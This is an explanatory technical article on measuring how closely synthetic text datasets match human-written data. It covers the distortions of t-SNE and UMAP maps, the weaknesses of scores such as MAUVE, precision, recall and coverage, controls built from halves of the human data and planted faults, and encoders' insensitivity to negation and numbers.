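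Overlap can also hide extreme outliers. t-SNE assigns even the most remote text as many neighbours as any other, so it has to place that text near some of them. Bergam and colleagues proved that in a t-SNE map of a large dataset, the gap between one point and all the rest is at most about 3.3 times the width of the rest. In practice, the gap was seldom more than 0.2 times the width.

In a test on 5,050 records of financial activity, t-SNE mixed the 50 fraudulent records, which were outliers, in with the rest. Principal component analysis (PCA), which plots data along the directions in which it varies most, kept them mostly separate. UMAP tends to put outliers even deeper inside clusters than t-SNE does. A synthetic dataset with 50 badly corrupted requests among 5,000 could therefore look cleaner on a t-SNE or UMAP map than it is.

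Some distortion comes from reducing the data to two dimensions, whichever algorithm draws the map. Suppose the vague request "Help me write something" is a neighbour of six specific ones, for a wedding speech, a cover letter, a sonnet and so on, but no two of the six are neighbours of each other. A faithful map would place all six within some distance of the vague request and farther than that from each other, but a flat map has room for only five such points. A 768-dimensional space has room for hundreds.

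Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, proved a general result about this kind of crowding. For all but a fraction $2^{-n}$ of the possible patterns of neighbours among $n$ texts, a map needs at least roughly $n/15$ dimensions to keep all neighbours closer together than all non-neighbours. That is about 133 dimensions for 2,000 texts.

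This result holds for almost all patterns, but not necessarily for almost all real datasets. In a typical pattern from the full list, each text is a neighbour of about half of the others, whereas real requests have a handful of close neighbours and thousands of distant ones. Snoeck and colleagues also studied patterns in which every text has the same small number of neighbours, and the required dimension grows far more slowly for these. For 2,000 texts with ten neighbours each, their formula gives a minimum of about 1.2 dimensions, which doesn't rule out a faithful two-dimensional map. The result also concerns individual neighbourhoods, so it is compatible with the proofs that t-SNE preserves large, well-separated clusters. The distortion in a particular map needs to be measured, and there are scores for doing so.

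### Two colours on one plot

Comparing two datasets on a t-SNE or UMAP map means judging how far apart two coloured groups are. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025) call this task investigating class separability and consider both methods unsuitable for it. They also consider them unsuitable for comparing distances between points, distances between clusters, and the density of clusters. They consider both methods suitable for finding a point's neighbours, identifying clusters and spotting outliers.

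They approve of t-SNE and UMAP for spotting outliers, citing a user study in which both worked better than PCA. This seems to conflict with the fraud example. The two may involve different tasks, since analysts often want to know whether a point belongs to a nearby cluster, while Bergam and colleagues studied points far from all the others.

Drawing two datasets on the same map can also mislead, because dots drawn later cover earlier ones. If 5,000 synthetic dots are drawn over 500 human ones, a dense synthetic cluster can hide the human dots inside it, and the synthetic data appears to include a topic that is missing from the human data. If the human dots are drawn last, a dense human cluster can hide a few synthetic dots, and the synthetic data appears to miss a topic that it covers. De Bodt and colleagues recommend small, transparent dots, with the larger group drawn first or all the dots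 drawn in random order.

Unequal sample sizes can make one dataset look more varied than the other when it isn't. Suppose 1% of the requests in both datasets are about beekeeping. A sample of 60 human requests has a 55% chance of containing none about beekeeping, while a sample of 600 synthetic requests has a 0.2% chance. More often than not, the map would show synthetic requests about beekeeping but no human ones. Equal samples make this error equally likely for either dataset, and larger samples make it rarer.

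An outline also doesn't show proportions. If half of the human requests are about code and 1% are about poetry, and the synthetic data has these the other way round, both datasets will have dots in both places, and their outlines could match exactly. The density of the dots doesn't solve this, because t-SNE adjusts its widths to the local crowding. A narrow topic with 500 requests can take up as much of the page as a broad topic with 500. Jeon and colleagues mention densMAP, a variant of UMAP that preserves density better.

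Another problem is that people choose which map to publish. Jeon and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers who use these methods, and eight had tuned the settings by hand to get a map that was easy to interpret or looked good, with well-separated clusters. Four said they did this without understanding what the settings did. Three used UMAP partly because they thought reviewers might criticise anything else. The team also reviewed 136 papers on visual analytics, the design of interactive tools for exploring data. t-SNE appeared in 75 and UMAP in 31, and more than 40% gave no reason for their choice of method.

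None of this research was about synthetic training data, but researchers in that field are probably also tempted to pick the map that supports their claim. If they want to show a match, they will prefer a map where the colours mix. Raising the perplexity can produce one, particularly when one of the samples is small. A reader who sees only the final map can't tell how many others the researchers tried.

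### A signal that people may miss

Maps can contain more information than a viewer notices. In *Synthetic Artifact Auditing*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier to detect whether a t-SNE plot included any synthetic data. Its average accuracy was 96.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Each plot showed either positive and negative film reviews or news articles on several topics. Some plots contained only real texts, and others contained texts by GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral or ChatGLM3, sometimes mixed with real ones. The colour of each dot showed the text's category, not its source. Wu and colleagues removed the axes and titles, and converted the images to greyscale so that the classifier couldn't rely on differences in colour scheme. The classifier learned from hundreds of plots made in the same way as the test plots.

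The language models wrote the synthetic film reviews from a prompt alone. These reviews were clearly separate from the real ones on the map, and the classifier's accuracy was 99.0%. The models wrote the synthetic news articles by paraphrasing real ones. The synthetic and real articles were mixed together on the map, and a viewer might well have concluded that they matched, but the classifier's accuracy was still 94.2%.

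Wu and colleagues think the boundary between categories reveals that text is synthetic. A model asked to write a positive review tends to write a very typical one, so positive and negative reviews separate more cleanly than in real data. Wu and colleagues also found that the boundary became sharper as the share of synthetic text increased.

It isn't clear how well this would carry over to instruction data. Requests don't usually come with labels like "positive" and "negative", although datasets that a model wrote from a list of categories might show the same sharp boundaries. The experiment also used older, word-based embeddings, Word2Vec and GloVe, while recent dataset papers tend to use sentence encoders. And a classifier trained on hundreds of plots has a big advantage over a reader looking at one. Still, the paraphrased news articles are a clear case where two kinds of text mixed on the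 map, yet the map contained enough information to detect a difference.

### How to make a map more trustworthy

The simplest improvement is to draw more than one map. If human and synthetic dots separate with five different seeds and at perplexities of 10, 30 and 50, the separation doesn't depend on one choice of seed or perplexity. De Bodt and colleagues recommend reporting the range of settings tried and putting additional maps in an appendix. Differences in rotation don't matter, since the axes have no meaning. But an impostor dataset would also separate at every setting, so agreement between t-SNE maps doesn't show that a gap is large.

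A PCA plot can confirm a gap between human and synthetic data because PCA projects the embeddings onto a plane, which can shorten distances but never lengthen them. Any gap on the plot is therefore at least as wide in the encoder's space. Overlap on the plot is much weaker evidence of a match. For the Wikipedia paragraphs, the first two directions accounted for only 6.6% of the variation, so two groups could overlap completely on the plot and differ in the other 93.4%. When t-SNE shows two clusters and PCA shows one, the difference between the groups may be small, or it may lie in directions that the PCA plot leaves out. Telling these apart requires a calculation in the full space.

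De Bodt and colleagues also recommend reporting how many neighbours the map preserves. For each text, find its ten nearest neighbours in the encoder's space, $N_{10}(x_i)$, and its ten nearest neighbours on the page, $N_{10}(y_i)$. The score is the average share that appear in both:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_{10}(x_i) \cap N_{10}(y_i)|}{10}.$$

A perfect map scores 1, while a map that placed 2,000 texts at random would score about 0.005. Scores in between are harder to judge because nobody knows the best score a flat map of a given dataset could achieve. In tests on four datasets, one of text and three from biology, t-SNE best preserved neighbours, while PCA and multidimensional scaling best preserved distances overall.

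Atzberger and colleagues used two related scores that distinguish between kinds of error. Trustworthiness, the score that accompanied the map of optimisation problems, falls when points that aren't neighbours in the encoder's space appear as neighbours on the map. This can make two datasets seem to mix, so a claim of overlap needs high trustworthiness. Continuity falls when neighbours in the encoder's space end up apart on the map. It needs to be high to support a claim of separation, because this error can make datasets seem more distinct than they are. Both scores are worth calculating for the human texts alone. If those texts make up only a tenth of the plot, the average across all points could be high even when most of the human texts are in the wrong place.

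These scores measure how well the map preserves the order of the distances, and an impostor dataset has the same order as the original. A map that turns a 4% difference into two widely separated clusters can therefore score as well as one where the gap is real. This is another reason to include the PCA plot.

Even a faithful map needs a second human sample as a baseline, and the easiest way to get one is to split the human data randomly into two halves. One map compares the two halves, and another, with the same settings, compares one half with a synthetic sample of the same size. If the second map looks no different from the first, it gives no reason to think that the synthetic data differs from the human data. If it has gaps or single-colour clusters that the first doesn't, the examples in those areas are worth reading.

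Since people tend to see what they hope to see, the comparison works better as a blind test. A researcher can make 19 maps that each compare two random halves of the human data and one map that compares human with synthetic data, then shuffle them and ask a colleague who doesn't know the answer to pick the odd one out. Someone who can't see any difference has a 1 in 20 chance of choosing correctly. All requests from the same person should go in the same half. Otherwise one person's near-identical requests will end up in both halves, making them match more closely than two independent samples would.

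## How can the match be measured without drawing a map?

Scores computed from the full embeddings, or from the words themselves, avoid the distortion caused by reducing hundreds of dimensions to two. Some measure how varied a single dataset is. Others measure how much wording two datasets share, how many texts in one have a close counterpart in the other, or how much the two differ as a whole. A synthetic dataset can match a human reference set perfectly on one score and badly on another.

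### Spread within one dataset

A common measure of diversity is the average cosine distance between pairs of texts. For $n$ texts with embeddings $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it is

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(x_i, x_j).$$

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used it in *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction* to compare their own datasets, WebR-Pro and WebR-Basic, with five others. They embedded 10,000 instructions from each dataset with all-mpnet-base-v2.

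| Dataset | Source of the instructions | Mean pairwise distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WebR-Pro | GPT-4o-mini, using web pages | 0.93 |
| WildChat | People chatting with ChatGPT | 0.93 |
| Magpie | Llama 3, without seeds | 0.92 |
| WebR-Basic | Llama 3, using web pages | 0.91 |
| Evol-Instruct | A model rewriting existing instructions | 0.88 |
| OpenHermes | A mixture of public datasets | 0.87 |
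| WebInstruct | Questions extracted from web pages | 0.84 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that their method produces diverse instructions without human effort, and the scores support that. But WebR-Pro's instructions are probably very different from WildChat's, despite the equal scores. In about two thirds of the WebR pairs, the instruction is a web page followed by a request to rewrite all or part of it. Such instructions are unlikely to make up two thirds of what people typed to ChatGPT.

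The scores can be equal because $D$ depends only on the average embedding, $\bar{x}$. If every embedding has length 1 and $n$ is large, then $D \approx 1 - \lVert \bar{x} \rVert^2$. Two datasets get the same score whenever their averages have the same length, even if they point in different directions. The score is also a poor measure of repetition. Fifteen requests with no similarity to each other, each copied 667 times, would score 0.93 too.

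The average distance from each text to its nearest neighbour in the same dataset does detect copies:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i} \min_{j \neq i} \left(1 - \cos(x_i, x_j)\right).$$

This score is 0 for the fifteen copied requests. It would also be 0 if every request appeared only twice, so it can't distinguish mild repetition from extreme repetition. Nearest neighbours get closer as a sample grows, so scores are comparable only between samples of the same size.

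### Shared wording

ROUGE-L compares two texts by the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both, not necessarily side by side. If that sequence has $L$ words and the texts have $a$ and $b$ words, the usual version of the score is $2L/(a+b)$. "Write a poem about autumn leaves" and "Write a short poem about leaves" have six words each and share a sequence of five, so they score 0.83. *Self-Instruct* used a cut-off of 0.7, so it would have rejected the second as a near-repeat of the first. "Compose some verse on fall foliage" asks for much the same thing but scores 0 against both because it shares no words with them.

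Researchers use shared wording between synthetic and human datasets mainly to look for copying, because there is no ideal amount of overlap. Two people who make the same request independently may share few words, while a high overlap can mean that the model copied. Lin, Nelson and colleagues (2026) looked for copying in *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services*, using 3,137 social-work notes that GPT-5.2 wrote as a stand-in for confidential records. Of the 210,039 distinct ten-token sequences in the synthetic notes, 13 also appeared in the real notes, and all 13 were stock phrases.

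### Counterparts in the other dataset

Precision, recall and coverage measure how many texts have a counterpart in the other dataset. To decide what counts as close, they draw a ball around each text. The ball's radius, $r_k$, is the distance from that text to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in its own dataset. For $n$ human texts $h_i$ and $m$ synthetic texts $s_j$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{m}\,\bigl|\{\, s_j : d(s_j, h_i) \le r_k(h_i) \text{ for some } i \,\}\bigr|,$$

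$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{\, h_i : d(h_i, s_j) \le r_k(s_j) \text{ for some } j \,\}\bigr|,$$

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{\, h_i : d(h_i, s_j) \le r_k(h_i) \text{ for some } j \,\}\bigr|.$$

Precision measures fidelity as the share of synthetic texts that fall inside a human ball. Recall and coverage both measure how much of the human data the synthetic data reaches, but recall uses the synthetic balls and coverage uses the human ones.

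Suppose $k = 1$ and embeddings are single numbers, so the balls are intervals. The human texts are at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the synthetic texts are at 0.5, 1.2, 1.5, 2.5 and 2.6.

| Text | Radius | Interval | Texts from the other dataset inside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human 0 | 1 | −1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Human 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 | 0.5, 1.2, 1.5 |
| Human 2 | 1 | 1 to 3 | 1.2, 1.5, 2.5, 2.6 |
| Human 3 | 1 | 2 to 4 | 2.5, 2.6 |
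| Human 10 | 7 | 3 to 17 | none |
| Synthetic 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 to 1.2 | 0, 1 |
| Synthetic 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 to 1.5 | 1 |
| Synthetic 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 to 1.8 | none |
| Synthetic 2.5 | 0.1 | 2.4 to 2.6 | none |
| Synthetic 2.6 | 0.1 | 2.5 to 2.7 | none |

All five synthetic texts fall inside a human interval, so precision is 1.0. Only the human texts at 0 and 1 fall inside a synthetic interval, so recall is 0.4. Four of the five human intervals contain a synthetic text, so coverage is 0.8.

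Precision is higher than the other two because it isn't lowered by human texts that the synthetic data misses, such as the one at 10. The human texts at 2 and 3 count towards coverage but not recall. The text at 3 is only 0.4 from a synthetic one, which is close given that most human texts are 1 apart. But the synthetic texts at 2.5 and 2.6 are so close together that their intervals are too short to reach either human text. Copying every synthetic text once would shrink all the synthetic intervals to nothing and reduce recall to 0, while coverage would stay at 0.8.

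Outliers cause a different problem. If the synthetic text at 2.6 moved to 15, far from every human text, all three scores would be 1.0. The moved text would fall inside the wide interval around the human outlier at 10, and its own interval would extend 12.5 on each side, so it would include the human texts at 3 and 10. The interval around the synthetic text at 2.5 would also grow to reach 2, because that text would have lost its close neighbour. With thousands of texts and a larger $k$, one text has much less influence, but a few outliers can still matter.

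The synthetic social-work notes matched real notes much less well on recall than on coverage. Lin and colleagues found a precision of 0.690, a recall of 0.144 and a coverage of 0.566. For real notes compared with other real notes, the figures were 0.806, 0.800 and 0.971. The synthetic notes reached 18% of the real notes' recall and 58% of their coverage. Tightly bunched synthetic notes would produce this pattern, as they do in the example.

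None of the three scores reflects proportions. Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, account for proportions by calculating how far the synthetic texts would have to move, on average, to turn into the human dataset by the shortest route. Call this distance $W$, the average distance from a synthetic text to its nearest human text $N$, and the average distance between human texts $\kappa$. Their scores are

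$$\text{fidelity} = e^{-N/\kappa}, \qquad \text{diversity} = e^{-(W-N)/\kappa}.$$

They use "diversity" to mean a form of coverage that takes proportions into account. In the example on the line, $W = 1.82$, $N = 0.42$ and $\kappa = 3.52$, so fidelity is 0.89 and diversity is 0.67. Most of the shortfall in diversity comes from the synthetic text at 2.6, which would have to be moved a distance of 7.4 to reach the human outlier.

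### Differences between whole datasets

Fréchet distance compares the averages of the two sets of embeddings, $\mu_h$ and $\mu_s$, and their covariance matrices, $\Sigma_h$ and $\Sigma_s$, which describe how widely the embeddings spread in each direction:

$$\lVert \mu_h - \mu_s \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_h + \Sigma_s - 2(\Sigma_h \Sigma_s)^{1/2}\right).$$

For points on a line, this is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. In the example it comes to 9.9, but without the outlier in the human data it would be 0.13. A distance of 0 means that the averages and covariances match, but one dataset could still form two tight clusters and the other a single cloud.

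Fréchet distances from different encoders aren't comparable either. *KnowledgeSG* (2024), which used the score on synthetic medical instructions, reports that one encoder gave values about ten times as large as the others. The researchers scaled that encoder's values down to match.

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares the average similarity within each dataset with the average similarity between them:

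$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(h, h')] + \mathbb{E}[k(s, s')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(h, s)].$$

Here $h$ and $h'$ are random human texts, $s$ and $s'$ are random synthetic ones, and $k$ is a similarity function, often a bell-shaped function of the distance between two texts. If the datasets have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the result is 0.

In the toy human set, five requests are about recipes, three about spreadsheets and two about cover letters. Let $k$ be 1 for two requests on the same topic and 0 otherwise. The average similarity between two random human requests is then $0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.38$. For dataset A, which has only recipe requests, MMD² is $0.38 + 1 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0.38$. Dataset B scores 0 because it has the human mix of topics, even though six of its answers are wrong. Dataset C, which has no human topics, scores 0.48. Dataset D covers all the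 human topics but scores 0.28 because most of its requests are about other things.

WebR-Pro and WildChat both have diversity scores of about 0.93, so with cosine similarity as $k$ in the formula, each dataset's average similarity to itself is about $1 - 0.93 = 0.07$. Whether the datasets match then depends on the average similarity between them, which can't be calculated from their diversity scores.

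A more flexible approach is to train a classifier to tell human embeddings from synthetic ones, then test it on texts it wasn't trained on. Researchers often report the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that the classifier gives a random synthetic text a higher "synthetic" score than a random human one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Lin and colleagues' classifier reached 0.966 on the social-work notes, even though the notes' precision was 86% of the attainable level. Nearly every synthetic note can have a real note nearby while the two sets still differ in some consistent way that a classifier can learn. The difference might be a serious flaw or a habit of punctuation, so a high AUC is a reason to read the texts the classifier is most confident about.

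Any of these scores can be used in a significance test that pools the texts, shuffles the labels "human" and "synthetic" many times, and counts how often the shuffled data produces a difference as large as the real one. This tests whether the datasets differ at all, which is rarely in doubt for large samples. *ASK-NN* (2026) compared several tests on human and GPT-4 texts, and most of them reliably detected a difference with moderately sized samples.

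### A test on five synthetic datasets

Seegmiller and Preum (2023), in *Statistical Depth for Ranking and Characterizing Transformer-Based Text Embeddings*, compared five synthetic datasets with the human-written data they were meant to resemble. They define a text's depth as 1 plus its average cosine similarity to the human texts, so more typical texts are deeper. They then calculate $Q$, the probability that a random human text is no deeper than a random synthetic one. If the two datasets have the same distribution, $Q$ is about 0.5. A lower value means the synthetic texts tend to be less typical than the human ones.

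The first four contain sentence pairs for testing whether one sentence follows from another, and the fifth contains short stories with questions about where things are. None of the five contains instruction data. Each comparison used 500 human and 500 synthetic texts.

| Synthetic texts | Human data | $Q$ | Reported p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human sentences with subject and object swapped | MNLI | 0.475 | 0.008 |
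| Human sentences changed from active to passive | MNLI | 0.477 | 0.014 |
| Human sentences with both changes | MNLI | 0.479 | 0.021 |
| SyNLI, written by a language model | MNLI and SNLI | 0.406 | below 0.0001 |
| SRQA-AUTO, written by grammar rules | SRQA-HUMAN | 0.313 | below 0.0001 |

Seegmiller and Preum conclude that all five differ significantly from the human data. The last two results are convincing, but the p-values for the first three look too small. With 500 texts on each side, the standard error of $Q$ in a rank-sum test is $\sqrt{(1/500 + 1/500)/12} \approx 0.018$. A value of 0.475 is 1.4 standard errors below 0.5, so its p-value should be about 0.17.

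The definition of depth also slightly favors the human texts, because it includes each human text's similarity to itself. With 500 texts, this adds about 0.002 to each human text's depth, and the median depths in the first three comparisons differ by only 0.002 to 0.003. Running the same test on two samples of human sentences would have shown how much of the difference was due to the method.

A $Q$ of 0.5 wouldn't have shown a match either, because synthetic texts on a single topic can be just as typical, on average, as human texts on many topics.

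### MAUVE and what it responds to

MAUVE, introduced in *MAUVE* (2021), is widely used to compare model-written text with human text. It was designed to measure two kinds of model error at once: writing texts that people wouldn't write, and failing to write the full range of texts that they would.

An encoder, originally GPT-2, embeds both datasets, and an algorithm called k-means sorts all the texts into clusters. Let $p$ be the share of human texts in each cluster and $q$ the share of synthetic ones. MAUVE compares both with a mixture, $r_\lambda = \lambda p + (1 - \lambda) q$. As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, the points

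$$\left(e^{-s\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, r_\lambda)},\; e^{-s\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, r_\lambda)}\right)$$

trace a curve, where $s$ is a scaling constant. The score is the area under the curve, which is 1 if the shares are identical.

For example, suppose human texts are split evenly between two clusters and 90% of synthetic texts are in the first. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the mixture has 70% in the first cluster and 30% in the second, and the divergences from it are 0.116 for the synthetic texts and 0.087 for the human ones. With $s = 5$, this gives the point (0.56, 0.65). Identical shares would give (1, 1).

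Researchers have used MAUVE on instructions as well as longer texts. *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) compared several instruction datasets with messages people had typed into Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots. It found a large gap for FLAN, a collection of older language tasks recast as instructions, and reported that filtering synthetic instructions raised their scores considerably. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compared user messages written by models with real ones from Reddit, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Models without instruction tuning scored 0.95 to 0.97, much higher than instruction-tuned models.

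The clusters turn out to matter more than the curve. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, examined what is lost by comparing clusters. The divergence between two distributions over texts $w$ splits into a part between clusters $c$ and a part within them:

$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(w) \,\|\, q(w)\bigr) = \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(c) \,\|\, q(c)\bigr) + \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(w \mid c) \,\|\, q(w \mid c)\bigr).$$

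MAUVE doesn't measure how varied the questions are within a cluster. If a cluster contains 50 human and 50 synthetic questions about tax, and the synthetic ones are all about the same deduction, the score is no lower than if they were as varied as the human ones.

This omission is significant. When Pimentel and colleagues used clusters to estimate how likely GPT-2 was to write particular texts, the estimates were negatively correlated with the true probabilities. Yet across eight versions of GPT-2, every divergence they tried agreed more closely with human ratings when computed on clusters. Two standard divergences did slightly better than MAUVE's own, so MAUVE's success seems to come from the embeddings and clusters.

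They then checked what texts in the same cluster had in common. Clusters learned from general web text could predict whether a review was positive, but predicted a text's topic or author poorly. Clusters could predict topic and author only when they were learned from a collection in which these varied a lot. A high MAUVE score is therefore weak evidence that two instruction datasets cover the same topics.

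Sources disagree about how much the encoder matters. *SynthTextEval* (2025), which presents a toolkit for evaluating synthetic text, describes MAUVE as robust to the choice of embedding. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) scored one synthetic dataset with several encoders and found that weaker ones could inflate the result. At the least, MAUVE scores should be reported with the encoder used, and scores from different encoders shouldn't be ranked together.

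### Tests that the nearest-neighbour scores failed

*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* reported that precision and recall can be swayed by outliers and can fail to show that two distributions are identical. It proposed replacing recall with coverage and precision with density. Density is the average number of human balls that a synthetic text falls into, divided by $k$. In the example on the line, density is 2.0.

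Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested these four scores and eight others against 30 criteria, using artificial data for which they knew what a good score should do. Density met 18 criteria, coverage 13, precision 11 and recall 9, while the other eight met between 9 and 13. Density and coverage therefore improved on precision and recall, but even density failed 12 criteria.

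The table lists which of the four main scores failed each test. A score responded wrongly if, for example, it stayed level when it should have fallen. It missed its limit if, in an extreme case, it wasn't within 0.05 of the expected value, usually 0 or 1.

| Test | Responded wrongly | Missed its limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Move one bell curve past another | None | Precision, recall |
| The same, with one outlier | Precision, recall | Precision, density, recall |
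| The same, with an extra variable that has extreme values | None | Precision |
| Widen one bell curve | Coverage | All four |
| Remove clusters one at a time | None | Precision, recall |
| Shrink nine of ten clusters together | Density, recall | Precision, recall |
| Remove clusters or invent new ones | Coverage | Coverage |
| Replace two clusters with one broad one | Recall, coverage | Precision, recall |
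| Differ in one dimension out of many | All four | All four |
| Place points on two spheres, one inside the other | All four | All four |
| Surround a sphere with a ring | Recall, coverage | Coverage |
| Round the numbers in one dataset | All four | All four |
| Change the sample sizes for two overlapping cubes | All four | Not tested |
| Change the units of one dimension | Precision, recall | Precision |

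Räisä and colleagues conclude that none of the scores can show whether a dataset is good in absolute terms, because the best attainable value varies from case to case. They also found that scores often kept changing with sample size, even at around 10,000 points.

They acknowledge that such simple data may seem unrealistic, but argue that a score that fails in simple settings is unlikely to work in complicated ones. This argument is more persuasive for some tests than for others. It's hard to think of anything in a set of requests that resembles two nested spheres, and rounding matters for tables of numbers. A difference in one dimension out of many is more worrying. Synthetic requests might match human ones in topic, length and tone but never contain a false assumption. If the encoder represented false assumptions in one direction out of 768, their absence would hardly change the distances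 between texts.

*MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) adds some evidence from real text. It tested nearest-neighbour precision and recall on text from a model that could choose either any word or only from the more probable ones. Earlier work suggested that the restricted setting gives more human-like text and the unrestricted one more diverse text. Precision should therefore have been higher for the restricted setting and recall higher for the unrestricted one, but both results were reversed, while MAUVE behaved as expected. The researchers were comparing their own score with its rivals, but the expected result did not depend on that score.

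### Comparing human data with itself

As with maps, comparing two random halves of the human data gives a baseline score. This baseline is valid only if the human-synthetic comparison uses the same encoder, settings and sample size. Repeating the split 100 times shows how much the score varies by chance. If the human-synthetic score falls outside the range of the human-human scores, sampling noise is unlikely to explain the difference.

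Without this control, a good result can look poor. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) includes a real-user baseline with MAUVE scores of 0.924 on coding tasks and 0.955 on writing tasks. Simulated users who scored 0.92 on the coding tasks would have almost no room for improvement, even though the maximum score is 1.

Lin and colleagues used facts extracted from case notes to compare 54 synthetic clients, each with several notes, to 1,331 real clients. The synthetic clients covered only 4.3% of the real ones, but a random sample of 54 real clients covered only 18.6% of the rest. Measured against this control, the synthetic clients' coverage was about a quarter of that achieved by real clients, which is poor but far better than 4.3% suggests.

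Sample sizes have to match because nearly all of these scores depend on sample size. MAUVE also involves chance in both the sampling and the clustering. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating private synthetic data, recommends repeating the MAUVE calculation with different random samples and reporting the average and its standard error.

### Planting known faults

Comparing one half of the human data with the other shows what score to expect from a perfect match, but not whether the score would fall if something were wrong with the data. To test this, a researcher can damage one half in a known way and compute the score again.

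Pimentel and colleagues used both controls on MAUVE and related scores. They compared 2,500 human-written web texts with another 2,500, first intact and then damaged in various ways. Deleting every "a", "an" and "the" made almost no difference, and texts without articles scored as closer to human writing than GPT-2's output did. Cutting each text to a third of its length had a larger effect. Shuffling the words, or removing all the common ones, made the texts score as completely different from the originals. Swapping the first halves of texts, so that each began on one subject and ended on another, also worsened the scores. A dataset could therefore pass despite an obvious grammatical defect, or score badly only because its texts were short.

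The position of an error can also matter. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, inserted many kinds of error and found that MAUVE with GPT-2 embeddings was insensitive to those at the beginning or in the middle of a text. This is likely because the embedding comes from the end of the text.

Wang and colleagues tested their scores by leaving out topics. They took ten topics, used half of the texts as the reference set, and built ten datasets from the other half, covering one to ten topics. They did this five times with academic papers and five times with Wikipedia articles. In all ten cases the diversity score rose by 0.013 to 0.025 per added topic, while the fidelity score showed no consistent trend. When they replaced topics with ones from outside the reference set, fidelity fell by about 0.01 per topic replaced. These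 are good results, but whole academic fields are much easier to tell apart than the kinds of request a synthetic dataset is likely to miss.

Planted faults also help interpret the size of a drop in the score. Suppose comparing two halves of the human data gives a coverage of 0.97, and removing a tenth of the topics from one half lowers it to 0.90. If a synthetic dataset also scores 0.90, it falls short by about as much as if it were missing a tenth of the topics, although the cause may be something else.

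An obvious way to plant a fault in instruction data is to shuffle the responses, so that each one is paired with the wrong instruction. The shuffled data is useless for training, but if the researcher embeds instructions and responses separately, as many comparisons do, every score stays the same because neither set has changed.

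## What does an embedding leave out?

An embedding mostly reflects a text's topic and wording. It gives much less weight to details that can decide whether an answer is right, such as a number or the word "not". A correct and an incorrect answer to the same question can therefore have almost the same embedding, so they will appear close together on a map and get a high similarity score.

### Why right and wrong answers look alike

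*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the question "Who owns over 15% of the company?" and two answers, "Investor Alice owns a 20% stake" and "Investor Alice owns a 5% stake".

Encoders often miss such differences because many of them, like all-mpnet-base-v2, were trained to pick out a text's partner from among randomly drawn texts. If the alternatives to a sentence about Alice's 20% stake are about bread and football, the topic alone is enough to identify the right one. The number would matter only if the alternatives included the 5% version, and random draws almost never produce such a close copy.

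Compressing a whole text into one vector can hide small mistakes. Many encoders, including all-mpnet-base-v2, compute a vector for each token and then average them. If one token in a 200-token response is wrong, the average may change little, because the other 199 vectors still come from the same words and may shift only slightly with the changed context. By default, all-mpnet-base-v2 also ignores everything after the first 384 tokens, so a mistake near the end of a long response may not affect the vector.

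### Negation

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", and with its own negation. Human raters gave the paraphrase a similarity of 0.96 out of 1. Across nine encoders, the headline's cosine similarity was 0.82 to 0.95 with the paraphrase and 0.93 to 0.97 with the negation. The negation scored higher than the paraphrase on eight encoders, and the two tied on the ninth.

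This happened less often in a larger test. Among sentence pairs that human raters scored above 0.8, the first sentence was closer to its negation than to its near-equivalent in about 23% of cases.

Part of this comes from wording, since a negation changes a word or two while a paraphrase changes most of them. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, compared reversals and restatements written to share the same proportion of their words with the original sentence. The reversals moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons. The test used only 20 original sentences, but it suggests that encoders respond to a reversed meaning, though less than to new wording.

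That helps little when checking responses, because a wrong answer often shares most of its words with a right one, and two right answers may share few. When Frias changed "withhold" to "administer" in an instruction about giving a study drug to patients with chest tightness, the similarity between the two versions was still 0.96.

*ALEE* (2026) tested encoders on four kinds of small change, and explicit negation was the easiest to detect. The encoders were worse at detecting changes that swapped who did what to whom, replaced a word with its opposite, or replaced a word with a broader term.

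### Numbers

Deng and colleagues wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number, and checked whether the question's embedding was closer to that of the correct answer. They repeated this with 17 other number formats. Thirteen encoders averaged 54% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. An encoder based on MPNet, the model underlying all-mpnet-base-v2, scored between 50% and 55% on every format. The best single result was 74%, for numbers such as 0.8.

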